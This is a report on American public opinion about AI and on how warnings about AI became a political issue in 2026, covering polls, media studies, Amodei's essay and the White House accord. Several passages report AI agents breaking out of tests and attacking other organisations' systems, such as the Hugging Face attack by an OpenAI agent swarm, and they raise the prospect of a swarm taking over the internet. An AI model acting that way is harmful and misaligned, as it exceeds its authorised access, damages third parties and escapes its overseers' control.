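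*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the American public's expectations of AI with those of Anthropic's own staff. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) gives the samples as 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees, who answered mostly the same questions in August. The two groups held similar views of what AI can do now, but 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers.

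Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups seem to reason alike about jobs but disagree about what AI will be able to do. Experience may explain some of that disagreement. Of the adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. But people who expect little from AI seldom apply to Anthropic, and those who work there may profit from optimism about it, so this survey can't show how much using AI changes a person's mind.

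The public's expectations are higher than the gap suggests. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the typical public response implied American growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the typical employee response implied 17.1%, compared with the usual 2% or 3% a year. The public would probably have given a lower number if asked about growth directly, because few people who think AI will save them an hour here and there have worked out what that would add up to across a whole country.

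None of this measures fear, because someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery may be looking forward to it. In Anthropic's larger survey, 48% of respondents put curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their three greatest hopes for AI.

### Slow down, pause or stop

Campaigners often cite polls as proof that the public wants a slowdown, a pause or a ban, but these are different requests, and the answers depend on how pollsters describe them. Besides AP-NORC's result, the table uses Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). It also uses two Fox News polls of voters, which Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Bevan (2026) in *To AI or Not To AI?* The last row comes from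 the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults (2025), published the same month the institute called for a ban on superintelligence.

| Source | When | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | September 2026 | How AI technology in the US is developing | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | How AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
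| Tech Newsday | May 2026 | The pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Bevan | Early 2026 | The use of AI | About 60% too quickly, about 33% about right |
| Balara | December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, about 20% rapid |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |

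The first two rows give similar figures, but they can't show whether opinion moved, or which way, from February to September, the months in which Altman declared that the singularity had begun and an AI agent attacked Hugging Face. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents were "not sure", while hardly anyone in AP-NORC's poll gave no opinion. If we leave out Pew's undecided respondents, 75% of the rest thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC's 65% looks like a fall of ten points. If a pollster had pressed the undecided and they had all chosen "about right", there would have been no change.

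The Fox News polls came about six weeks apart, too little time for opinion to change much, so the difference between 60% and 80% probably comes from how the questions were asked. The December question offered only two choices, and "careful" is an attractive word. But only two voters in ten chose speed, even though the question included the usual argument for it, competition with China. That result is still informative, because the same argument persuaded Chalmers's audience at West Point that no American government would stop.

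Pollsters can also change an answer by telling people who supports a proposal. In April 2023, YouGov told respondents that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed the pause letter, and around 60% supported a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question but added that other experts disagreed, and found 51% in support and 25% against. The second version gives a better idea of how a pause would fare in a real campaign, where opponents would advertise against it.

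Support for a ban can depend on when it would end. The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause "until safety is proven". People who think a superintelligence can never be proven safe could support this pause, and so could people who expect proof soon. Someone could support it and also tell CBS News that development should slow down but not stop. The institute's result doesn't show whether support for a permanent ban is widespread or rare, so campaigners should not cite it as evidence that the public wants one.

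Few people want AI to advance faster, however the question is worded. Only 2% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too slowly, AP-NORC found 8%, and even the Fox News question that mentioned China raised support for speed to only 20%. A politician would find few supporters for accelerating AI for its own sake and many for slowing it down, but would not yet know how far those supporters would accept fewer jobs, higher prices or a loss of military advantage in return.

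### Whether arguments change minds

The best-known attempt to measure persuasion took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, asked an audience to vote before and after a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark spoke in favour. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against. The vote was 67% to 33% in favour beforehand and 64% to 36% afterwards. The opponents won under the rules because they had gained votes.

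Three points is a small gain, and it may have had nothing to do with the speeches. A side that starts with two-thirds of the audience has more people to lose. Suppose that 9% of the people on each side changed their vote at random, perhaps because they found the question hard or pressed a different button the second time. The supporters would lose 9% of 67, or 6 points, and gain 9% of 33, or 3 points. The final vote would be 64% to 36%, the same as in Toronto, even if no argument had persuaded anyone. A second audience that voted before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much random switching to expect.

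The audience was also self-selected. People who attend a debate about AI have probably heard many of the arguments already, which makes them harder to persuade than people who haven't. Their initial vote was fairly close to the 61% in the Reuters poll of Americans a month earlier, but that doesn't mean they would react like the general public. The Munk vote gives some reason to doubt that one good debate transforms opinion, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of years of headlines.

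Media researchers have mostly described what those headlines convey. Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, and his colleagues examined the amount and tone of AI news and identified four stories people tell about the technology. One warns of extinction, one urges faster development (which supporters call effective accelerationism), one concentrates on current harms to society, and one tries to balance the risks. This classification shows which accounts are available to readers, but finding out which ones they believe takes a different kind of study.

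Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts with 57 interviews of people who work in AI. They held 30 interviews in 2021, before ChatGPT's launch, and 27 in 2023, after it. They looked for "frames", the ready-made patterns that people use to interpret something new, and found three recurring arguments: whether experts design an AI's abilities or the abilities emerge when companies train larger systems, whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up.

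These arguments affect each other. Someone who thinks of AI as a calculator will find it hard to see why anyone would slow its development to prevent a takeover, while someone who thinks of it as a mind may start to worry before hearing any of Chalmers's argument. Anthis and colleagues point out that people fall back on a familiar frame and overlook nuanced positions, which makes policy harder. This account is plausible, but the study was designed to build a theory and did not test one. They interviewed professionals, whose views may differ from those of newspaper readers, and their design cannot show that any article changed anybody's mind.

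The tone of public debate can change without anyone changing their opinion. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users in 117 countries, from its launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. The discussion became more critical, mainly because sceptics joined it late. Most early enthusiasts did not turn against ChatGPT. For example, if 70 of the first 100 speakers are favourable and 80 of the next 200 are, the favourable share falls from 70% to 50% even though nobody has changed their mind.

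Early and late users differed in what they had to lose. People in jobs that need programming or mathematics tended to join early and approve, while people who write for a living joined later and approved less. The researchers predicted that users in individualistic countries would speak up early and be more positive. These users did speak up early, but they were more negative. The data end before the pause letter, so they can't show how the extinction warnings affected opinion. They do show that an observer who judges public opinion by its most vocal members may mistake the arrival of new speakers for a change of mind among earlier ones.

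Polls of representative samples avoid that mistake, and the trend they show does not fit the idea that warnings steadily frighten the public. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes to AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, most of all among young adults. The improvement followed the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Either the warnings had no lasting effect on general attitudes, or something else, such as using a helpful chatbot, outweighed them.

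The cooling has several possible causes. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably, and that seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. It also found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, while self-reported knowledge of AI hardly changed. A parent whose child hands in essays written by ChatGPT can conclude that AI is bad for schools without having heard of Bostrom. Worry about jobs and schools may make people more willing to believe a warning about extinction, but no poll has followed the same people long enough to show that.

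### The charge that extinction talk distracts people

Many critics object that the debate makes the public worry about the wrong things. Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued this in their reply to the pause letter, which had cited their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the real harms come from the acts of people and companies that deploy AI. They named the exploitation of workers, the use of other people's data for private profit, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

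They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell machine-made material from human work, but they thought fear and hype about powerful digital minds overshadowed those proposals. They wanted companies to document and disclose what data they train on, and the builders to be accountable for the results.

The reply contains two objections that are easy to confuse. The first is that people who come to think of AI as an independent mind may hold the machine responsible for what its makers decided, as Klingebiel said of OpenAI's claim that its model "went rogue". The second is that people who are thinking about extinction have less concern left for problems such as an unfair hiring program. Evidence against the second objection does not refute the first, because an account of AI can mislead people about who is responsible without reducing their concern for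 other problems.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later widened the charge in a paper published in *First Monday* in April 2024, which grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope that technology will carry humanity beyond its present limits. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to clearer thinking, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that members use the prospect of utopia or extinction to justify building unsafe systems, and that this draws attention away from algorithmic bias and environmental damage.

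Critics of the paper object mainly to its grouping of seven movements. Ozy Brennan, who writes about effective altruism, complained that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as one movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The paper's claim of a shared history is better supported, since several of the same people promoted transhumanism, attended the Singularity Summits and later warned about AI. But that history doesn't settle whether their ideas are true, and attending the same conferences doesn't mean they share a plan. Some signatories of the 2025 statement on superintelligence, including a prince and a retired admiral, had no obvious connection with any of the seven movements.

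### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The claim about attention is the part researchers can test, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in 2025 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They ran three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to search the data afterwards for a publishable result.

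Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read different sets of news headlines. One set presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, another covered harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third covered its benefits. The researchers then measured how much people worried about the catastrophic risks and about the existing harms. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the headlines.

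Readers of the catastrophic headlines worried more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which counts against the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts people from those harms. In every group, people worried much more about immediate risks, including biased decisions and lost jobs, than about extinction.

The samples were large enough to make this a useful null result. The three experiments averaged 3,600 participants each. With 900 people in a group, a researcher can estimate the difference between two groups to within about 0.09 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale where answers typically vary by one point. A distraction big enough to change how people talk about AI would very likely have shown up. A tiny one might not have, and it could still matter if it built up over years.

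The experiment differs from ordinary life in three ways, the most important being its questionnaire. To find out whether people still cared about biased algorithms, the researchers had to ask, which reminded everyone of the problem. In the terms of the 2023 surveys, they measured worry after a prompt. Gebru and her co-authors could reply that the danger lies in what people think of when nobody asks. An experimenter could test this by having people read the headlines and asking them a week later to name the AI problems that most need solving.

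The experiment also measured only how people answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas the public has read about killer machines for years. The participants had all lived through that coverage too. If earlier warnings had reduced concern about present harms across the whole population, they would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the effect.

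Research on climate change suggests that worry and attention should be measured separately. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear pushes out an old one. The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of this idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British residents before the pandemic and during its first months, and found no fall in their concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) also found little sign of a limited supply of worry, but found that people paid less attention to climate change while the virus dominated the news.

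Hoes and Gilardi therefore give good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or lost jobs. They did not test how budgets or lawmakers' time are allocated, and these are more limited than people's concern. An editor with one AI reporter has to choose which story to assign, and a committee that devotes a two-hour hearing to superintelligence can't also use it to question a company about its hiring software. A survey of newspaper readers can't show whether legislators neglected present harms, which would require examining the laws.

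### Fatigue and fatalism

Repeated warnings might also fail because people tire of them and stop noticing, or because people believe them and conclude that nothing can be done. Fatigue would call for fewer or newer warnings, while fatalism would call for giving people something they can do about the risks.

The 2026 polls show no clear sign of fatigue. Concern was high in every survey that asked about it, and general attitudes to AI were getting worse. But if some people had grown numb to talk of extinction while others had begun to worry about data centres or their jobs, the change would not show up in answers to a general question about AI. Failed predictions could also cause fatigue. Someone who remembers Musk promising human-level AI for 2025 may take the next date less seriously, even when it comes from a better forecaster.

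Fatalism is easier to find, at least in individuals. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed for the story in Fortune, could picture driverless trucks on his highway day and night. He brought up the film *Terminator*, then said that he could do nothing to control AI and that "It's going to evolve." One man's remarks don't establish a trend, and he talked about his job as much as about killer robots. Still, one would expect such remarks from someone who has often heard about a danger but has never heard what a truck driver could do about it.

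The best evidence on frightening messages comes from other subjects, mainly health. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants and found that appeals to fear moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired, and the appeals worked better when they also told people that they could do something effective. The average effect may be smaller for AI, because people can respond to a health warning by giving up cigarettes or booking a cancer screening, but no private citizen can inspect a data centre.

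Believing that AI will keep advancing does not seem to stop people from wanting rules for it. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey tended to see the development of advanced AI as inevitable, yet nearly three-quarters wanted it to be slow and heavily regulated. They preferred that international scientific organisations and government regulators, rather than AI companies, decide how it develops. The institute campaigns for such rules and chose the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but most respondents did not dismiss regulation as pointless.

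Nobody seems to have published a long-term experiment on the effects of repeated AI warnings. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to receive one of three weekly messages for six months: a warning about AI, the same warning with a practical suggestion such as writing to a legislator, or news about something else. They would need to ask participants how worried they were, whether they had done anything about AI, and, before mentioning it, what concerned them most. The question about action would be the most useful for detecting fatalism, because people who have given up may still tell a pollster that AI frightens them.

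## How warnings became a political issue in 2026

Public opinion does little to explain why AI became a political issue when it did. Almost the same share of Americans told pollsters in February and September 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly. Politicians' behavior changed far more. By mid-September, members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session so they could do something about AI. Two weeks after calling efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", President Trump signed a safety agreement with six technology companies on 29 September.

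### Two theories of how issues reach the agenda

Governments face more problems than they have time to deal with. Agenda-setting is political scientists' term for the process by which an issue gains the attention of the public and lawmakers, and John Kingdon wrote the best-known account of it, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about health and transport, and concluded that three things usually have to coincide before a government acts. People must see a condition as a problem that government should solve, a workable proposal must be ready, and the politics must be favourable, perhaps because an election is near or the public mood has changed. Kingdon called such moments "policy windows". They tend to close quickly, so someone he called a "policy entrepreneur" has to be ready to promote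 the proposal as a solution to the problem.

A solution can exist before the problem it is later used to solve. Kingdon's example was public transport, which its supporters offered as a solution first to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and later to dependence on oil.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied how disasters affect the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at almost the same time. The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* in 1989 is an example. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law in 1990.

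Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, put the theory more bluntly in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026): "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." But Birkland did not think disasters were enough by themselves. He found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention more than hurricanes did, because seismologists and engineers had organised to argue for it.

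The theories are compatible, since Kingdon also thought that disasters draw attention to problems, but they can predict different timing. If an event is enough, politicians should respond soon after it. If politicians also need a proposal and a political motive, they may ignore the event for weeks and then take it up all at once.

### July and August

By Birkland's definition, the July attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent was a weak focusing event. It was sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but it did little damage and left no town or industry of victims to lobby for a law. The public also learned about the attack before it learned of OpenAI's part in it.

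The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down. They said the world lacked "the technical and governance tools" to do it deliberately. One such tool might let one company verify that another had stopped training a model.

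The statement's signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, along with Amodei and Clark of Anthropic. Their argument was about automated research, and the statement does not mention Hugging Face. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that going slower would help but nobody was willing to stop alone.

John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose four companies would each accept a slower pace if the other three did, but each fears looking weak if it says so first. All four will then race, though none wants to. A public statement can resolve this without changing anyone's opinion, by showing each company what the others think.

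Meta reported another incident in early August, and Anthropic disclosed one on about 10 September. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counted four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 26 August, the independent evaluator METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

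Congress began to take up the issue in early September. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a law that would force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. By 11 September, House members were pressing Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel their recess.

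### Nine hours on 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He conceded that the attack had hurt no one and cost little. But he feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

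Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give outside experts the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not anyone else did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way.
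3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The other heads of the leading laboratories replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

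Amodei probably persuaded his competitors of very little. They replied quickly to a 3,800-word essay, and people rarely abandon a firm opinion within an hour of reading something. Altman, at least, was already leaning toward Amodei's position, since he had told *Fortune* the day before that OpenAI was delaying its listing because of safety work. By going first, Amodei made it safer for his competitors to say the same thing, much as Schulman had hoped the employees' statement would.

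Amodei had changed his mind about a slowdown. The 2023 pause letter had made little sense to him because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Years of public arguments for a slowdown had not convinced him, but by his own account, faster progress and the Hugging Face attack did.

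### A dare, a "conspiracy" and a divided Congress

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, was the first prominent opponent to answer, that same night. He argued that a slowdown would let China catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop", meaning an attempt to manipulate voters.

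On Monday 14 September Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and Johnson mostly deferred to the White House. House Democrats met privately the next day to discuss AI, and Sanders arranged for experts to brief senators on Wednesday. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat running for re-election, called for sweeping action.

The parties were not completely divided. Hawley was investigating OpenAI, and Sanders was due to speak at the same AI conference as Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. But members of both parties doubted that Congress could do anything. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked ABC News whether Congress had even passed a budget. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but the recommendation had little effect.

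ABC News offered two more hopeful precedents, the 2008 bank rescue and the response to COVID-19, when rival parties acted together quickly. They are poor guides to September 2026 because voters in both cases were already losing jobs, savings or relatives, while the most serious warnings about AI agents were about what they might do in the future.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies on 29 September. It was a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, and he called it "morally binding". The same day he promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

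### How one set of facts produced several coalitions

Sanders, Sacks and Amodei had all read about the same break-in, but Sanders called for a ban, Sacks defended speed and Amodei proposed a plan for coordination. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), by Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, helps to explain why their responses differed. Jedlička starts from an old idea in sociology, that people respond to a situation as they interpret it. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. He argues that the effects of AI likewise depend on what people think AI is.

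An interpretation becomes politically important when it gives people a common identity, a goal and a reason to think the goal is legitimate. They can then organise, and their opponents organise against them, which Jedlička calls mobilisation and countermobilisation. On this account, someone who sees the Hugging Face attack as an early sign of lost control will want the whole industry to slow down. Someone who sees a careless company will want an investigation, and someone who sees a race with China will think either response would help China.

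Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting the technological singularity, whether or not it ever arrives. The events of September 2026 were far smaller than the upheavals he has in mind, but they followed the same pattern, because politicians were responding to a swarm that did not yet exist.

Jedlička's prediction about who would join which side fits events less well. He imagines "AI-loyalists", who are AI entrepreneurs and people whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy. But in September, AI entrepreneurs asked for a slowdown and the president resisted. Jedlička was describing a possible later stage, after AI has displaced many more workers, and he offers his historical comparisons as aids to thought, not proof. The paper helps explain why the same event leads to opposite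 demands, but it isn't evidence of how much any one interpretation influenced Trump or Congress.

### Four rival causes

The public debate about the singularity may have caused the political response or only accompanied it. Hawley's investigation, Sanders's campaign for a ban and the pleas to cancel the recess all came before 12 September, so Amodei's essay cannot have started them, although it may have added to the pressure. The researcher's resignation came so close to the other events that nobody could separate its effect from theirs.

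**The incidents** are the best explanation for why warnings became a political issue. Hawley was investigating one of them, and Amodei named the same one as a reason for his essay. They also influenced the accord, in which the companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino traced that wording to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise described the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures.

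About eight weeks passed between Hugging Face's announcement and Amodei's essay, and Hawley opened his investigation only in the last of those weeks. This delay suggests that the incidents alone don't explain why warnings became a political issue. One break-in was evidently not enough, and even several needed interpreting. A court clerk or a bank manager who heard that software had stolen the answers to a test would probably have thought of ordinary hacking. It took people who had spent years arguing about loss of control to present the theft as a small version of something catastrophic.

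**Data centres** made AI unpopular for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. People in many towns objected to their use of electricity and water, and opposition came from both parties. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the White House meeting on 29 September was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump said afterwards that the executives had agreed to calm the opposition by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs, and he predicted that data centres would become "very popular".

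This helps to explain why Trump wanted to be seen with the executives, but not the terms of the accord they signed. Its four layers of control concern the behaviour of models. An auditor who checks whether a model can help to make a chemical weapon does nothing for a town worried about its electricity bills. If data centres had been the main cause, the accord would probably have dealt with power and water.

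The midterm elections explain the haste better than anything else. The vote was 51 days away when Berkowitz wrote that legislators had suddenly realised there were "points to be won by cracking down". Some of those points were unusually easy to win because so many voters trusted neither party on AI. But an election alone doesn't explain why politicians took up AI. The 2024 presidential election came after both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, and Congress did not beg to stay in session then.

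**Company interests** may have shaped both the essay and the accord. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting him decide the remedy. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, and a company in the lead may lose little if everyone slows down. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A ban like the one Sanders wanted would have been much worse for the companies than audits. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when an extreme demand makes a moderate one easier to accept.

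Company interests explain the accord better than they explain July's *Pacing the Frontier*. Most of its 1,171 signatories do not run a company, and they asked for a government effort that could one day limit their employers. Many may own shares in those employers, which would give them a financial interest, but it would be odd for them to request a slower industry if they cared only about money.

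These causes do not exclude one another. If Congress would have acted only with both an incident and an election, removing either would have prevented the response, and it would make no sense to attribute 60% of it to one and 40% to the other. It is more useful to ask what each cause contributed. The incidents gave Congress a problem to address, the election gave it a motive, and data centres provided an audience that already disliked the industry. The remaining question is whether the proposal came from the debate.

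### What the accord took from the essay

If Amodei's essay influenced the accord, some of his proposals should reappear in it seventeen days later.

| Amodei's essay, 12 September | The accord, 29 September |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the access of employees | An independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether controls work |
| Common safety standards among companies | Regular meetings to set standards and best practices |
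| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | None |
| Governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment | A remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | None, though the US and China had separately agreed on a channel for AI incidents |

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry" to his proposal for embedded evaluators. He has an obvious interest in having been influential, and the similarity is weak evidence that his proposal influenced the accord. Both could have drawn on an older source, such as the pause letter, which had asked for independent audits three and a half years earlier.

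The accord may also have a source outside the AI debate, in American rules on financial reporting. Since 2002, managers of American listed companies have had to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. Larger companies need an outside auditor to check that assessment, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditor. The accord applies much the same structure to models instead of accounts, so a company lawyer could have drafted that structure without reading Amodei, Bostrom or Good.

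The lawyer would have needed the debate to know what to control. Under the accord, companies monitor their models' capabilities and "alignment", a word that came into politics from people who worry about machines with the wrong goals. In 2009 the scientists at Asilomar mostly doubted that such machines would ever pose a serious threat. The accord therefore seems to have taken its subject from the debate, though its form could have come from corporate law or common sense.

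Accounts of the accord's origins also give Amodei a smaller part than the dates suggest. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that the idea came out of a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had started thinking about it during a state dinner the week before. The report relies on one unnamed source. But Zuckerberg himself said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

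Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown. If Gold's source is right, he was the policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, even though he rejected the essay's main conclusion. Amodei and his allies had helped to make politicians want an answer, and Zuckerberg offered one that a president opposed to limits could sign. An early draft of the accord would largely settle how much the essay influenced it. If the draft contained a limit on pace that was later removed, the essay had more influence than the final text shows. The essay may have added little beyond urgency if the accord was built around auditors and directors from the start.

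None of the principal politicians said that the arguments had persuaded them. Trump praised the companies for "self-policing" and said their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance welcomed the chance to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks, who had suspected a bid for regulatory capture, was content with an agreement that imposed no regulation, and credited Trump's leadership. Amodei also signed the agreement, but told reporters it was only "a start".

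### Why attention produced audits and not a slower pace

By 29 September, politicians in Washington had given many speeches. Hawley's investigation went further because it could uncover evidence. The executive order that Trump signed on the day of the accord only required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Congress had passed no legislation on the subject. Attention to the warnings had led almost directly to a promise by companies, without politicians first imposing any duty on them.

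Kingdon's theory explains this fairly well. By September the problem was widely recognised, and the election gave politicians a reason to respond to it. But they could choose only among proposals that were ready and that the president would accept. Audits met both conditions, because accountants had long done something similar and Trump gave up nothing by agreeing to them.

A limit on pace met neither condition. Trump opposed it, and its supporters had not worked out how to impose it. The 1,171 employees had admitted in July that the world lacked the tools. Anyone adopting a limit in September would have had only a few weeks to decide what to measure, how to verify it in a competitor's laboratory and what to do about China. Amodei's essay stated the goal but left most of these questions open, as Hassabis noticed the day it appeared.

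In studying earthquakes, Birkland similarly found that the engineers who did best after a disaster had already agreed on what to build. AI researchers had agreed on a warning by July 2026, and on 12 September the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace. On 29 September, all four companies signed the accord, which did not include a slower pace.

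## What AI companies promised and whether they kept to it

The accord was at least the third set of safety promises that leading AI companies had made to governments in just over three years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also signed the two earlier sets, so outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies did.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined them in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Finally,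 they promised to reward people who find flaws, watermark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on each model's abilities and limits, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies were to start immediately and continue until regulations covered the same issues. But nobody was responsible for checking on them, and a breach carried no penalty. The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company whose next model fell slightly short of GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the same company's previous best.

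The most thorough check on these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

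The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better matched what the first group was already doing. If so, part of the score reflects existing practice rather than the effect of a promise. For example, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which most would do anyway as marketing.

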